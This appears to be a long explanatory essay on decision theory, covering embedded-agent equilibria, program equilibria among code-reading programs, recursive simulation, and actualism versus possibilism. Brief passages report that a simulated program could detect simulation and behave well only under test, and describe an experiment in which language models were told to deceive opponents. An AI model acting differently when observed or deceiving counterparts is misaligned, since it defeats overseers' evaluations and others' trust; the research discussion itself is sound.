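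Mutual cooperation can be an embedded equilibrium in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each player believes that both will defect with a tiny probability ε and that both will otherwise cooperate, so she gives no probability to their making different moves. If she supposes that she defects, she is certain that the other player defects too, however small ε is. She therefore compares a payoff of 3 for cooperating with 1 for defecting, whereas a player checking for a Nash equilibrium would compare 3 with 5. Both cooperate, as both predicted. The players need ε, or some limit in which it shrinks to zero, because an agent certain of its own act can't work out what it would infer from a different act. Mutual defection is also an embedded equilibrium if the players agree that neither can infer anything about the other's act from her own.

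The main theorem resembles Kalai and Lehrer's and covers endless games in which the players see every move and know their own payoffs. If each agent's beliefs give some weight to the true universe and don't rule out any possible history, then with probability arbitrarily close to 1, the agents eventually come arbitrarily close to a subjective embedded equilibrium. If they all start with the same beliefs about universes, their play also comes close to that of an embedded equilibrium. If their beliefs about themselves are independent of their beliefs about others, the result is Kalai and Lehrer's convergence to Nash equilibrium, so anything new comes from a connection between those beliefs.

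Meulemans and colleagues provide a grain of truth for a broad range of universes by imagining a device that answers questions about the predictions of programs that can themselves consult it. They prove that such a device exists mathematically, but no computer could run it. All the agents must consult the same device, which already makes their predictions of each other consistent, so they don't really know each other only from their moves.

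### Twins who have to find each other out

In a simpler example without this device, two agents run the same program but don't know it. They play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, and each cares only about the current round, so threats don't affect their choices. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Each agent starts with some probability that the other is an exact copy of itself. If the other isn't a copy, the agent assumes that the other's policy was drawn independently from the same pool as its own.

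With these payoffs, defecting always gains an agent 1, and the other agent's cooperation always gains it 2. An agent that reasons evidentially should therefore cooperate if doing so raises the probability that the other cooperates by more than one half. This increase equals the probability that the other is a copy.

Suppose that this probability starts at 10%, so both agents defect in round one. Copies always make the same move and strangers often don't, so each round in which the moves match is evidence of a copy. Suppose also that 2% of the policies in the pool never stop defecting against a defector, and that half of the others still defecting stop in each round. The agents' confidence then rises as follows:

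| Rounds of mutual defection so far | Probability that the other is a copy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10% |
| 1 | 18% |
| 2 | 30% |
| 3 | 44% |
| 4 | 58% |

After four rounds of defecting together, both twins are confident enough to cooperate, and they cooperate from then on. But if at least a ninth of the pool never stopped defecting, the probability would never rise above one half, and the twins would defect forever. That would also be a subjective embedded equilibrium, so whether the twins cooperate depends on the beliefs they start with.

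With the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the agents would cooperate under the same condition as an FDT agent that is unsure whether the other player runs the same program.

### Whether this justifies evidential reasoning

Meulemans and colleagues argue that an agent that is part of the world it predicts should reason evidentially. CDT treats an act as an intervention from outside, but no outside force intervenes when an embedded agent decides. They think an agent that ignores what its choices reveal will predict less accurately and do worse. They also claim to capture much of what FDT aims for without its logical counterfactuals. Their agent never has to suppose that a known program gives a different output, because it is uncertain which program it is running.

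In the twin example, Meulemans and colleagues' agents behave as FDT recommends, but not in general. The example with two universes has the same probabilities and payoffs as the one where a laboratory tested players' blood and paired carriers of a cooperative gene with each other. One universe could contain two carriers, and the other universe two non-carriers. A follower of FDT who knew this would defect, since the other player doesn't run her program, but the embedded agent cooperates. Meulemans and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that their measure of similarity picks up any connection between policy and environment, whatever its source.

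Meulemans and colleagues take their rule for choosing from *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2018), which describes a difficulty similar to the gum case. In its example, a parasite makes people unwell and also attracts them to cats, so EDT recommends against petting a kitten. The paper describes two ways of extending EDT to a series of choices. When someone estimates how she will feel today, she can count only today's petting as evidence, or she can also count her plan to pet the kitten tomorrow. Meulemans and colleagues use the first version.

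The tickle defence may help here, since an agent that has long observed its own behaviour should learn little from one more typical act. But an unusual act could still be strong evidence, and whether cooperation is an embedded equilibrium depends on what the agent would learn from such an act.

Causal theorists object, as Everitt and colleagues summarise, that an act under one's direct control shouldn't change one's beliefs about things it doesn't causally affect. A causal theorist can still use most of the embedded framework. She can have beliefs about universes, favour simple ones, and learn about other players from her own past acts, as Everitt and colleagues' causal agents do. In the twin example, she too would be 58% confident of facing a copy after four rounds of mutual defection. But in every universe she considers, the players choose independently once the history is fixed, and she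 gains 1 by defecting. So she defects, and can correctly predict that her copy will too. She earns less than the evidential twins, but her predictions needn't be any less accurate. Causal and evidential theorists have long disagreed, in the case of exact copies, about whether such lower earnings show that the agent chose badly.

Meulemans and colleagues give two reasons for basing their agents on EDT. It allows forms of cooperation that CDT rules out, and it suits current AI models, which estimate conditional probabilities and can't easily represent interventions. The first reason will persuade only someone who already thinks that twins should cooperate, and the second is a matter of convenience. The convergence theorem doesn't show that EDT is the right choice either, because it shows only that agents using EDT approach equilibria made up of evidential best replies.

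Meulemans and colleagues also describe agents that have beliefs only about environments, including one in which the agent's move causes the other player's move in the same round. If these agents give that environment enough initial weight, they too learn to cooperate, and the threshold is the same as for the embedded twins. Their explanation is false, since neither player causes the other's move, but nothing they observe contradicts it. The twins' success therefore doesn't show that the twins' reasoning is correct. Meulemans and colleagues reply that Occam's razor favors the hypothesis of a twin over that of an environment that copies one's moves. That seems right, but it supports only the belief that one has a twin, which a causal theorist can also hold.

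Being in equilibrium is even weaker support when the players don't know the rewards in advance or see only part of what happens. Meulemans and colleagues prove that any set of deterministic policies can then be a subjective embedded equilibrium, given suitable beliefs. For example, an agent might believe that any change in its routine would lead to disaster, and so never test that belief. Ordinary Bayesian agents can get stuck in the same way, but an embedded agent can also take its own change of routine as evidence that it lives in a bad universe. Experimenting at random could correct such beliefs, but it would be dangerous if they were true.

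## One-off games between programs that read each other's code

Suppose Nora and a stranger play the prisoner's dilemma only once, so neither can learn from the other's past moves or punish a defection later. Each submits a computer program that receives the other program's source code and returns "cooperate" or "defect" as that player's move. The two programs form a program equilibrium if neither player could gain by submitting a different program while the other player's program stayed the same.

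In this game Nora literally chooses a program, and the stranger's source code is its data. Her program gives a move for every source code it might receive. She can treat his program as a fixed text and still affect his move, because his program reads hers before choosing a move. A follower of CDT would defect against her exact copy in the next room, but here she can have an ordinary causal reason to submit a program that cooperates. However, two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium, since nothing Nora submits can change the move of a program that ignores its input.

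Unlike people, programs can show each other their source code. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025), a survey of open questions for economists, lists this ability first among the things that might make AI agents strategically distinct.

### Cooperating only with an exact copy

The simplest program that sustains cooperation compares the other program's text with its own. It cooperates if they are identical and defects otherwise. Preston McAfee described it in 1984, and J. V. Howard, Ariel Rubinstein and Moshe Tennenholtz each published versions of it over the next twenty years. The program can get its own text because programmers know how to write programs that reproduce their own source code.

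If Nora and the stranger both submit this program, they get 3 each. If she submits anything else, his program defects, and she gets 1 at most. So neither player can gain by switching.

But the equilibrium breaks if Nora adds a comment line to her program. The computer skips comments, which are notes for human readers, so her program runs as before, but its text no longer matches the stranger's. Both programs therefore defect, and each player gets 1. Caspar Oesterheld, who researches such games, points out in Filan's interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026) that an extra space would do the same. So would writing "if the programs differ, defect, otherwise cooperate" in place of "if they are the same, cooperate, otherwise defect". Two players who can talk beforehand might agree on an exact text, but people who write complicated programs separately, perhaps years apart, probably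 won't produce the same one.

It is hard to say which differences a more robust program should ignore. Filan notes that the two wordings don't behave alike, since each cooperates with its own text and defects against the other. Oesterheld says that researchers share an intuitive idea of robustness but haven't defined it formally. This problem is close to Hanson's question about which program an object runs. The copy-only program uses the narrowest answer, counting only its exact text as the same program.

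Checking for fragments of an opponent's code can be worse than checking all of it. Oesterheld recalls a tournament from around 2014 in which many programs searched each other's code for particular words. He thinks the winner contained the right words but defected anyway.

Comparing texts is fragile, but it can support a wide range of outcomes. Tennenholtz proved in 2004 that a program equilibrium can achieve a set of payoffs exactly when two conditions hold. The players must be able to produce the payoffs by choosing their moves independently, at random if necessary, and each player must get at least as much as she could if the others tried to minimize her payoff. Results of this kind are known as folk theorems. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player can get at most 1 if the other defects. So in one equilibrium, Nora always cooperates and the stranger cooperates half the time, which gives her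 1.5 on average and him 4. Each program plays its agreed part if the other has the agreed text, and defects otherwise. Nora gets much less than the stranger, but she would get at most 1 if she submitted any other program.

### Cooperating on the strength of a proof

A more robust program looks for a proof that the other program will cooperate with it, cooperates if it finds one, and defects otherwise. This design came from unpublished work by Vladimir Slepnev, and Barasz and colleagues published it in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014).

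Two such programs cooperate, though it may seem that they would wait for each other forever, or find nothing and defect. Let S be the statement that both programs cooperate, and suppose there is a proof of S. Then there is a proof that the stranger's program cooperates, so Nora's program finds it and cooperates. His program likewise finds a proof that hers cooperates, and does the same. So if S has a proof, S is true. The proof system that the programs use can prove this implication too, so by Löb's theorem, which also led to the spurious proof about the $5 and $10 bills, it can prove S. Both programs find the proof and cooperate.

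This argument depends on what the programs do with proofs, not on their exact wording, so differences in comments and spaces don't matter. The stranger can't exploit Nora's program either. If his program defects against hers and the proof system proves only true statements, her program will find no proof that his cooperates, so it will defect and he will get 1.

Like Soares and Fallenstein's version of UDT, this design needs an unlimited search for proofs, so no computer can run it as described. Andrew Critch showed in 2019 that the programs can still cooperate if they search only for proofs up to some length, such as a million characters. Barasz and colleagues' paper also covers a wider family of programs, but according to a note added in 2021, versions of its results with such limits had not yet been proved.

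The proof-based program also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, so Nora gets 3 when she could have had 5. Barasz and colleagues describe a more prudent version that cooperates only if it can also prove that the other program would defect against one that always defects. When the other program is proof-based, this second proof requires the extra assumption that ordinary arithmetic is consistent. If arithmetic were inconsistent, every statement would be provable, including that the constant defector cooperates, and the proof-based program would then cooperate with it.

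### Cooperating after a simulation

Nora's program could also find out what the stranger's program does by running it on her source code, and then play the same move. But if his program does the same, hers simulates his, which simulates hers, and so on forever, so neither ever returns a move.

Oesterheld's *Robust program equilibrium* (2018) avoids this infinite regress with a small change. The program cooperates outright with a small probability ε, and otherwise simulates the other program and copies its move. If both players submit this program, each run has a chance ε of ending the chain of simulations, so the chain ends with probability 1, after 1/ε runs on average. With ε at 0.05, the average is 20 runs, and the chance of needing more than 100 is about 0.6%. The last run always cooperates and each earlier run copies the next, so both programs cooperate with probability 1.

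A larger ε makes the chain shorter but also makes the program easier to exploit. Suppose the stranger submits a program that always defects. Nora's program cooperates with probability ε and otherwise copies his defection, so he gets

5ε + 1(1 − ε) = 1 + 4ε

This is no more than the 3 he would get by cooperating if ε is at most 1/2.

He can sometimes do better by defecting only part of the time. Say that his program defects with probability d when it faces Nora's. Her program copies a separate run of his, with fresh random numbers, so it defects with probability (1 − ε)d, whatever his program does in the real game. On average he gets

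3 + 2d − 3(1 − ε)d − (1 − ε)d² = 3 − (1 − 3ε)d − (1 − ε)d²

On the left, 2d is what he gains by defecting against a cooperator, and 3(1 − ε)d is what he loses when Nora's program defects against a cooperator. The last term corrects for cases where both defect, because he then gets 1 instead of the 2 that the other terms would give him. If ε is at most 1/3, any defection lowers his average. If ε is 0.4, always defecting gets him only 2.6, but defecting one time in six gets him about 3.02. Occasional defection does better because Nora's program usually cooperates when he defects, whereas it usually defects against a constant defector. So the two programs are in equilibrium only if ε is at most 1/3.

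Oesterheld compares the program to tit-for-tat, because the deepest run opens with cooperation and each later run copies the move before it. With the payoffs used here, tit-for-tat deters constant defection in the endlessly repeated game if δ is at least 1/2, and alternation if δ is at least 2/3. Setting δ to 1 − ε gives the same upper limits on ε as before, 1/2 and 1/3. In a later paper, *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022), the limit on ε is 2/3, because a lone defector gets 4 instead of 5.

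Nora's average payoff from each design depends on what it meets:

| Nora's program | Exact copy of it | Same design, reworded | Always cooperates | Always defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy-only | 3 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Proof-based | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Prudent proof-based | 3 | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| Simulating, ε = 0.1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0.9 |

### Reading a program and running one

Nora's program has to read the stranger's program as a program, and follow how its parts produce a move, to prove something about it. Simulation only requires being able to run his program, so Nora's can treat it as a black box and learn its output by observation. The sales director learned how her rival responds to a price cut in the same way, except that Nora's program can observe the response before the real game.

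This matters most when the source code is available but nobody understands it well. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, point out that it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about the output of a large neural network, though running one is routine. Proving things about an arbitrary program is hard even for specialists, while the simulating program takes only a few lines of code, as *A failed solution to open-source game theory* shows. The same essay warns that the simulating program may take a long time to run. In a tournament that Filan entered, the organisers disqualified programs that ran for too long.

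A simulation also shows only what a program did on one run, whereas a proof can cover every run. In an example from Cooper and colleagues, Nora has $3, which she can keep or send to the stranger. If she sends it, the money doubles to $6, and he can either keep it all or return $4. Suppose her program simulates his once and sends the money if the simulated run returns the $4. He can submit a program that keeps everything a quarter of the time. Her program then sends the money 75% of the time, and he averages $2.25 instead of the $2 he would get by always returning the $4. If her program simulates his twice and sends the money only if both runs return the $4, his average falls to about $1.69. He then does best by always returning the $4, and Nora ends up with $4 instead of $3.

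Simulation works only if the simulated program can't detect that it is being simulated. Otherwise, it might cooperate in the simulation and defect in the real game. A proof about the program's code could account for this, but a test run would miss it.

Oesterheld shows that a program that proves and a program that simulates can cooperate with each other. If there is a proof that the simulating program cooperates, the proof-based program finds it and cooperates, so the simulating program also cooperates, either outright or by copying. The simulating program therefore cooperates if there is a proof that it does. By Löb's theorem there is such a proof, so both cooperate. Another proof-based design, which cooperates if it can prove that its own cooperation would imply the other program's, also cooperates with both.

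The prudent version is harder to satisfy. Suppose it requires a proof that the other program would defect against a constant defector at least 95% of the time. A simulating program with ε = 0.1 does so only 90% of the time, so the prudent program defects against it. The two cooperate if ε is 0.05 or less. The copy-only program and these sturdier designs always defect against each other, except that the simulating program occasionally cooperates outright.

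### How far simulation reaches

Copying the other player's move isn't enough when there are three players. If a program cooperates outright with probability ε = 0.1 and otherwise simulates both of the other players, each simulation can start two more. When all three players submit this program, each copy has a one in nine chance of ever finishing.

Cooper and colleagues solve this by having each program set the depth of its simulations before it starts any. The program reads a sequence of random numbers until it reaches one below ε, and treats that number's position as a time step. It then simulates all the programs at earlier time steps by giving them a shortened version of the sequence. Since the simulated programs are always on earlier steps, the process ends. The simulations show how every program acted on those steps, so the program can respond to the whole history, as a player in a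 repeated game can.

They prove a full folk theorem for simulation when all the programs read the same random sequence, which means the players can achieve any payoffs that a coordinated strategy could produce, as long as each player gets more than the others could hold her to. If each program has its own random numbers, simulation can't achieve everything that Tennenholtz's text comparisons can.

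Their counterexample involves three pirates with 30 gold pieces. If all three cooperate, they get 10 each. If any defect, each defector normally gets 14 and each cooperator gets nothing, but if all three defect, the third in numerical order gets nothing. Any pirate can instead hire a lawyer. One lawyer can't stop a defector, but if two pirates hire lawyers, everyone gets 9. Any two pirates can therefore limit the third to 9, so by Tennenholtz's theorem there is a program equilibrium in which each gets 10.

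Suppose the programs simulate each other with separate random numbers, and the first pirate's program defects three-quarters of the time. She can ensure that each of the other programs detects the defection at most three-quarters of the time, independently of the other and of whether she really defects. If they respond by hiring lawyers, both do so only 9/16 of the time, and she averages 10.75. If they respond by defecting, she averages about 10.66, so she gets more than 10 either way. With a shared random sequence, the other two would almost always detect a defection in the same games, the ones where she really defects, so two lawyers would reliably punish her.

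Cooper and colleagues prove that, without shared randomness, no programs that respond to each other only by simulation can guarantee the pirates 10 each, provided that the programs don't punish a defector by never finishing. Simulation without shared randomness does give a folk theorem for games in which each player's payoff is a sum of separate effects from each player's move. The prisoner's dilemma is such a game if a lone defector gets 4, but not if she gets 5. Even when she gets 5, the simulating program can still sustain cooperation, as the limit of 1/3 shows. Exactly which outcomes simulation can support without shared randomness is an open question.

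### Simulating both players together

*Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) studies two AI agents that watch the same simulation of their game before they move. The agents don't need to read any code, because the device that runs the simulation shows them what both did in it.

One simulation isn't enough to sustain cooperation if the simulated agents have no simulation device of their own. A real agent who has seen a simulation knows that she is real and that her move can't affect what the other agent sees, so she defects even if the simulated agents cooperated. The other agent defects for the same reason, which makes mutual defection the only equilibrium outcome. Kovarik and colleagues compare this to playing two rounds when only the second counts.

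In the full version, the simulated agents also have the device, as do the agents in the simulations they watch, and so on. Each time, the device has a small chance of refusing, say 1%, so the chain eventually ends. An agent sees the results of all the simulations nested below it but can't tell whether it is in a simulation that another agent is watching. Only the real agents receive payoffs, and the simulated agents care only about those payoffs.

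Suppose both agents defect if they see a defection in one of the simulations and cooperate otherwise. With a 1% chance of refusal, each agent runs 100 times per game on average, and only one of those runs is real. An agent that counts its runs as a thirder does will think it has a 1% chance of being real. By defecting, it would gain 2 if it is real but lose 2 if it is simulated, because the defection would spread up the chain to the real game. So it cooperates, and it would expect to gain from defecting only if the chance of refusal were above 50%. This matches the threshold for δ in the endless game with permanent punishment.

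Kovarik and colleagues prove that, in general, recursive joint simulation is strategically equivalent to an endlessly repeated game in which the deepest simulation is the first round. The folk theorems for repeated games therefore apply to it, and the equilibria include unwelcome ones. For example, one agent could have to accept being exploited whenever the number of simulations is a multiple of ten, because the other would defect permanently if it refused.

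The agents in this game make their own decisions, whereas the players in a program game are the people who submit the programs. Once Nora has submitted a program that cooperates with its copy, the program can't revise that decision. An agent watching a simulation could change its mind, and it cooperates partly because it doesn't know whether it is real or a simulation. Kovarik and colleagues acknowledge that it can be hard to build a simulation that the agent can't distinguish from reality.

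### Programs written by language models

Until recently, people had to write the programs for these games by hand. In *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had a language model, OpenAI's o4-mini, write them. The two players took turns. On each turn, the model was given the other player's latest program, wrote one in response, and then revised it using error messages and the results of trial games.

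Lin and colleagues tested this on three games in which each player has three moves and both get the same payoff. In one of them, the players get 11 each if both choose their first move, but lose 30 each if one chooses the first and the other the second. The programs quickly reached the best outcome in all three games. They did less well in a task where two agents move around a grid and must collect food together. Some attempts came close to the best score, but the average varied widely and fell towards the end. Lin and colleagues say the method isn't yet stable.

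Players have no incentive to exploit each other in any of these games, and the best outcome is easy to find in a table with nine cells, so success in the three small games may have little to do with reading code. The finished programs also didn't read each other's code; the language model read the other player's code only while writing its own program. In a one-off prisoner's dilemma, this would remove the reason to cooperate, because the stranger's program can't punish Nora's program for defecting if it never reads Nora's code.

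Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested language models on reading and writing code separately. For the reading test, they took 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma from a public library and asked the models whether each would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. They removed the comments and replaced the names of the strategies so a model couldn't rely on a label such as "Tit For Tat". The best model, o4-mini, was right 88.0% of the time. When they also replaced nearly every other name in the code with meaningless strings, it was still right 84.2% of the time. Strategies that involved chance were harder for the models to classify.

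These results suggest that language models could ignore changes of wording that would defeat the copy-only program. But they would still misjudge about one program in eight, even when asked only about a single, very simple opponent. Predicting what a program will do is probably harder when its opponent is also reading its code.

In the writing test, the model Kimi K2 wrote programs for both players. Each program received the other's code and played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, with the payoffs used here. The players then saw each other's programs and wrote new ones, until they had played ten sets of games. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner repeated the experiment ten times. They told some players only to maximise their own payoffs, some to do so without deception or exploitation, and others to deceive where it would help. They also ran the experiment with a game about collecting coins on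 a grid.

Players of every type generally did best against the ones told not to deceive or exploit. Those players lost only a moderate amount to the other types, and the deceptive players didn't do much better than their opponents. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then used the average payoffs to simulate a population in which more successful types become more common. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population made up entirely of either the cooperative type or the deceptive type was stable. In the coin game, the players told only to maximise their payoffs took over.

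The programs examined each other's code most in the first set of games and much less afterwards. In the prisoner's dilemma they also became simpler, and most turned into variants of tit-for-tat. The players kept adapting to their opponents. A second language model judged that all but 9.9% of the later strategies, across both games, showed some reaction to the opponent's previous program. But most of the reading now took place between sets of games, when the players wrote their next programs.

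This is a sensible way to play ten rounds, because a program can respond to the other's moves without looking at its code. So the experiment provides little evidence about the one-off game, where a program has no earlier moves to respond to and can make its cooperation depend on the other program only by reading or running it.

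## Procrastination and the choices of one's later self

A player who has submitted a program can't change its moves afterwards, but a person who makes a plan can still do something else when the time comes. When she decides what to do now, she can treat her later conduct as part of the decision or as a fact to predict.

Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter gave the best-known example in 1986. An editor invites Professor Procrastinate to review a book. He is the best person to do it and he has the time, but if he accepts he won't write the review. Nothing will stop him from writing it. He will just keep putting it off. From best to worst, the possible outcomes are:

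1. He accepts and writes the review.
2. He declines, and the editor has to find someone less suitable.
3. He accepts and doesn't write it, so the review is very late or never appears.

Actualists say he should decline, because accepting would actually lead to a worse outcome than declining. They treat his later conduct as data. Possibilists say he should accept, because accepting is part of the best course of action open to him. They treat both the reply and the writing as program. Both sides agree that he can write the review. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019), they disagree about which of the things he can do are options that matter morally.

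Jackson and Pargetter were actualists, but they thought that whether Procrastinate ought to accept depends on which options we compare. He ought to decline if we compare only the two replies, but he ought to accept and then write if we compare whole courses of action. He can't do both. In a passage that *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009) quotes, they argue that he can still do everything he ought. He ought to decline only because he wouldn't write if he accepted, so if he did accept and write, he would have had no obligation to decline.

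*The Stakes of the Actualism-Possibilism Dispute* (2009) quotes Jackson and Pargetter's distinction between evaluating an option and selecting the right set of options, which they say depends on the question one wants to answer. Their position is consistent, but it has the odd result that Procrastinate ought to accept and write, yet it isn't true that he ought to accept. The editor has also asked only for a yes or a no, and Jackson and Pargetter answer that question as any other actualist would.

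### Excusing vice, and advice that ends badly

The main complaint against actualism is that it lets people escape obligations by having bad characters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a murderer who will kill ten people tomorrow unless he kills one today. Nothing forces him to kill anybody on either day. Under actualism, he should kill one person today, because that is the better of the two outcomes that would actually happen.

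Possibilism has the opposite problem, since following it can predictably lead to the worst outcome. Suppose somebody asks Procrastinate, a doctor, to examine a patient's scan, and the patient will die if Procrastinate agrees but doesn't look at it. Under possibilism, he should still agree, even if he is certain not to look.

A friend who knew Procrastinate would surely tell him to decline. The possibilist Fred Feldman replies that the best advice is sometimes false. Suppose a contrary child always does the opposite of what he is told, and hundreds of lives depend on his turning right. We shouldn't tell him to turn right, although that is what he ought to do. This explains how a possibilist friend could tell Procrastinate to decline, but it doesn't help Procrastinate himself, who can hardly give himself advice that he knows to be false.

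Possibilists also distinguish between conditional and unconditional obligations. Procrastinate ought to accept and write, but given that he won't write, he ought to decline. This brings the two views closer together, but to apply the conditional obligation, he has to know whether he may take "I won't write" as given, which was the original question.

Christopher Woodard tests possibilism on a case that involves only self-interest. A man who is afraid of flying is thinking of buying a plane ticket. He would do best to buy it and fly, but if he buys it, he won't board and will waste his money. Woodard finds it hard to believe that what the man would do after buying the ticket is irrelevant to whether he should buy it. Michael Zimmerman, a possibilist, answers that the man controls whether he boards, so he should buy the ticket and use it.

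Possibilism can excuse vice too. Suppose Andy can either play video games or read the philosopher Peter Singer tonight, and can give his spare money to charity tomorrow in either case. The two plans that include giving are equally good, and no other plan is better, but he will in fact give only if he reads Singer. Possibilism allows him to play video games, because doing so is part of one of his best courses of action. Actualism requires him to read Singer, because otherwise he won't give.

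### What a present intention can secure

Holly Goldman, who published an earlier version of the Procrastinate case, also described a case in which all the acts happen at once. Jones is driving through a tunnel behind a slow truck. Her best option is to stay in her lane without accelerating. Changing lanes would disrupt the traffic, though less if she accelerated. Accelerating without changing lanes would make her hit the truck.

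Jones is changing lanes without accelerating. If she takes the lane change as given, she should accelerate, but if she takes her speed as given, she should stay in her lane. If she follows both pieces of advice, she accelerates while staying in her lane and hits the truck. Goldman concluded that an agent shouldn't hold fixed anything she is freely doing at the moment of choice, so Jones should compare the four combinations of lane and speed and pick the best.

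Douglas Portmore applies a similar idea to later acts. In *What Are Our Options?*, he argues that a person's options at a given time are the acts that are "scrupulously securable" by her then. Roughly, a later act is an option for her now if she could now form an intention that, together with attitudes she is permitted to have, would lead her to perform it. He calls this view securitism.

Under securitism, what Procrastinate ought to do depends on whether resolving now to write the review would lead him to write it. Suppose it would, but he is about to accept, intending to break his word. He ought to accept and write, because he can change his dishonest intention. If he would put the review off whatever he resolved now, he ought to decline. The simpler forms of actualism imply that he ought to decline in both cases, while possibilism implies that he ought to accept in both.

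The condition about attitudes excludes some ways of securing an act. Suppose that at 2 p.m. a man can make sure he eats a healthy dinner only by irrationally convincing himself that his life depends on it. On Portmore's view, the healthy dinner isn't one of the man's options at 2 p.m. In *Acts, Attitudes, and Rational Control*, Portmore also argues that we shouldn't hold fixed certain beliefs, desires and intentions that an agent is going to form, because she has as much control over those as over her acts.

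The commenter's definition of a program in the 2009 thread did not explain how to tell what we control. Securitism suggests a test for control over one's later self. A later act is part of the program if some suitable intention formed now would bring it about, and otherwise it is data. Evidence can help to show whether an intention would have that effect, although Procrastinate may never have formed the relevant intention.

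The second Procrastinate still escapes an obligation because of his bad habits, so possibilists aren't satisfied. *Against Securitism, the New Breed of Actualism in Consequentialist Thought* (2015) objects that securitism makes morality more demanding for virtuous people, who can secure more good acts than others.

Jacob Ross raises a different problem. In his example, kidnappers will corrupt a good woman, Sally, through no fault of hers. In five years she will choose whether to kill two people, one person or nobody. Nothing she could intend today would lead her to kill nobody, but she could make sure that she kills only one. Securitism therefore permits her, as of today, a course of action that includes killing one person, yet when the time comes it will require her to kill nobody. Ross thinks that what she ought to do in five years shouldn't change in this way. A securitist can reply that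 today Sally has no more power to prevent that one killing than she would have if somebody else were going to commit it.

All these views assume that there is a fact about what Procrastinate would freely do. *Probabilism* offers a solution for people who think that freedom requires an open future, with no such fact. Procrastinate could still treat his later conduct as data, by basing his decision on the chance that he will write the review. If accepting and writing the review is worth 10, declining is worth 5, and accepting without writing it is worth 0, then accepting has the higher expected value when he is more than 50% likely to write it.

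### Four Saturdays

A person can also be wrong about what her later self will do. In *Doing It Now or Later* (1999), the economists Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin work out how much such a mistake can hurt her.

In their example, a woman has to write a report on one of the next four Saturdays and will miss that day's film. The cinema is showing a mediocre film this week (worth 3 to her), a good one next week (5), a great one the week after (8), and a Johnny Depp film in week four (13). The report is equally valuable whenever she writes it, so she only has to compare the films.

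She is biased towards the present. On any Saturday she counts that day's cost in full and every later cost at half. The cost of writing in each week therefore depends on when she considers it:

| When she considers it | Write in week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before week 1 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 4 | 6.5 |
| In week 1 | 3 | 2.5 | 4 | 6.5 |
| In week 2 | – | 5 | 4 | 6.5 |
| In week 3 | – | – | 8 | 6.5 |
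| In week 4 | – | – | – | 13 |

A naive person assumes that her later self will do whatever looks best to her now. In week 1, the loss from writing is 3 now and seems to be 2.5 if she waits a week, so she goes to the mediocre film and plans to write in week 2. In week 2, the loss is 5 now and seems to be 4 if she waits another week, so she goes to the good film. In week 3 she compares 8 with 6.5 and goes to the great one. In week 4 she has to write, so she misses the Johnny Depp film. Each week she treated her later choices as program, although she could make only that day's choice.

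A sophisticated person treats only the present Saturday's choice as program and her later choices as data, which she predicts correctly by working backwards from the deadline. She knows that in week 3 she would compare 8 with 6.5 and put the report off, so if she waits in week 2, she will end up writing in week 4. In week 2 she therefore compares 5 with 6.5, writes the report and misses the good film. Knowing this, in week 1 she compares 3 with 2.5 and waits.

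Someone who could fix the whole schedule before week 1 would choose from the top row of the table, with all four Saturdays as part of her program. All four costs are then in the future, so she halves each one and picks the lowest, 1.5 for week 1, when she misses only the mediocre film. O'Donoghue and Rabin judge how well each person does from this earlier point of view, because from there she weighs all the weeks equally.

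Possibilists also treat later choices as program, but they needn't make the naive person's mistake. They hold that she ought to do the best she can, which doesn't require predicting that she will. If she ought to weigh the weeks equally, a possibilist would tell her to write in week 1.

Naivety can lead to large losses even when the bias is small. Suppose the cost of writing starts at 3 and rises by 5% a week for 50 weeks, and she discounts later costs by only 10%. Waiting one more week always seems to lower the cost by 5.5%, since 0.9 × 1.05 is 0.945. If she is naive, she waits until the last week, when the cost is about 34. If she is sophisticated, she is never more than two weeks late, because a three-week delay seems to raise the cost by 4%, and her cost is at most 3.31.

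### When predicting oneself makes things worse

Predicting one's later choices correctly doesn't always help. In another of O'Donoghue and Rabin's examples, the same four films are showing, but the woman has a coupon for any one of them and can't afford the others. Acting now brings an immediate reward instead of an immediate cost. Judged from any earlier time, the Johnny Depp film is the best choice.

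If she is naive, she skips the first two films because she expects to wait for the last one, which she values in advance at 6.5. In week 3 she compares 8 today with 6.5 next week and uses the coupon on the great film. If she is sophisticated, she foresees that she would do this in week 3, so in week 2 she would compare 5 today with half of 8 next week and go to the good film. In week 1 she foresees that too, so she compares 3 today with half of 5 and uses the coupon on the mediocre film. She reasons backwards, as in the ten-round prisoner's dilemma, and here too the result is poor.

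A sophisticated person can also act too early to keep herself from acting too late. Suppose she has to write a paper on Friday, Saturday or Sunday. The paper will be worth 12 if she writes it on Friday and 18 if she writes it on Saturday or Sunday, when she has a full day for it. She will miss a basketball game worth 3 on Friday, a college football game worth 8 on Saturday, or a professional one worth 13 on Sunday. Saturday is best, with a net value of 10, compared with 9 for Friday and 5 for Sunday. But she halves the value of anything that comes later, including the benefit of the paper. On Saturday, writing would therefore be worth 9 − 8 = 1 to her and waiting until Sunday would be worth half of 5, or 2.5, so she would wait. She foresees this on Friday, so she compares writing that day, worth 6 − 3 = 3, with writing on Sunday, worth 2.5, and writes on Friday.

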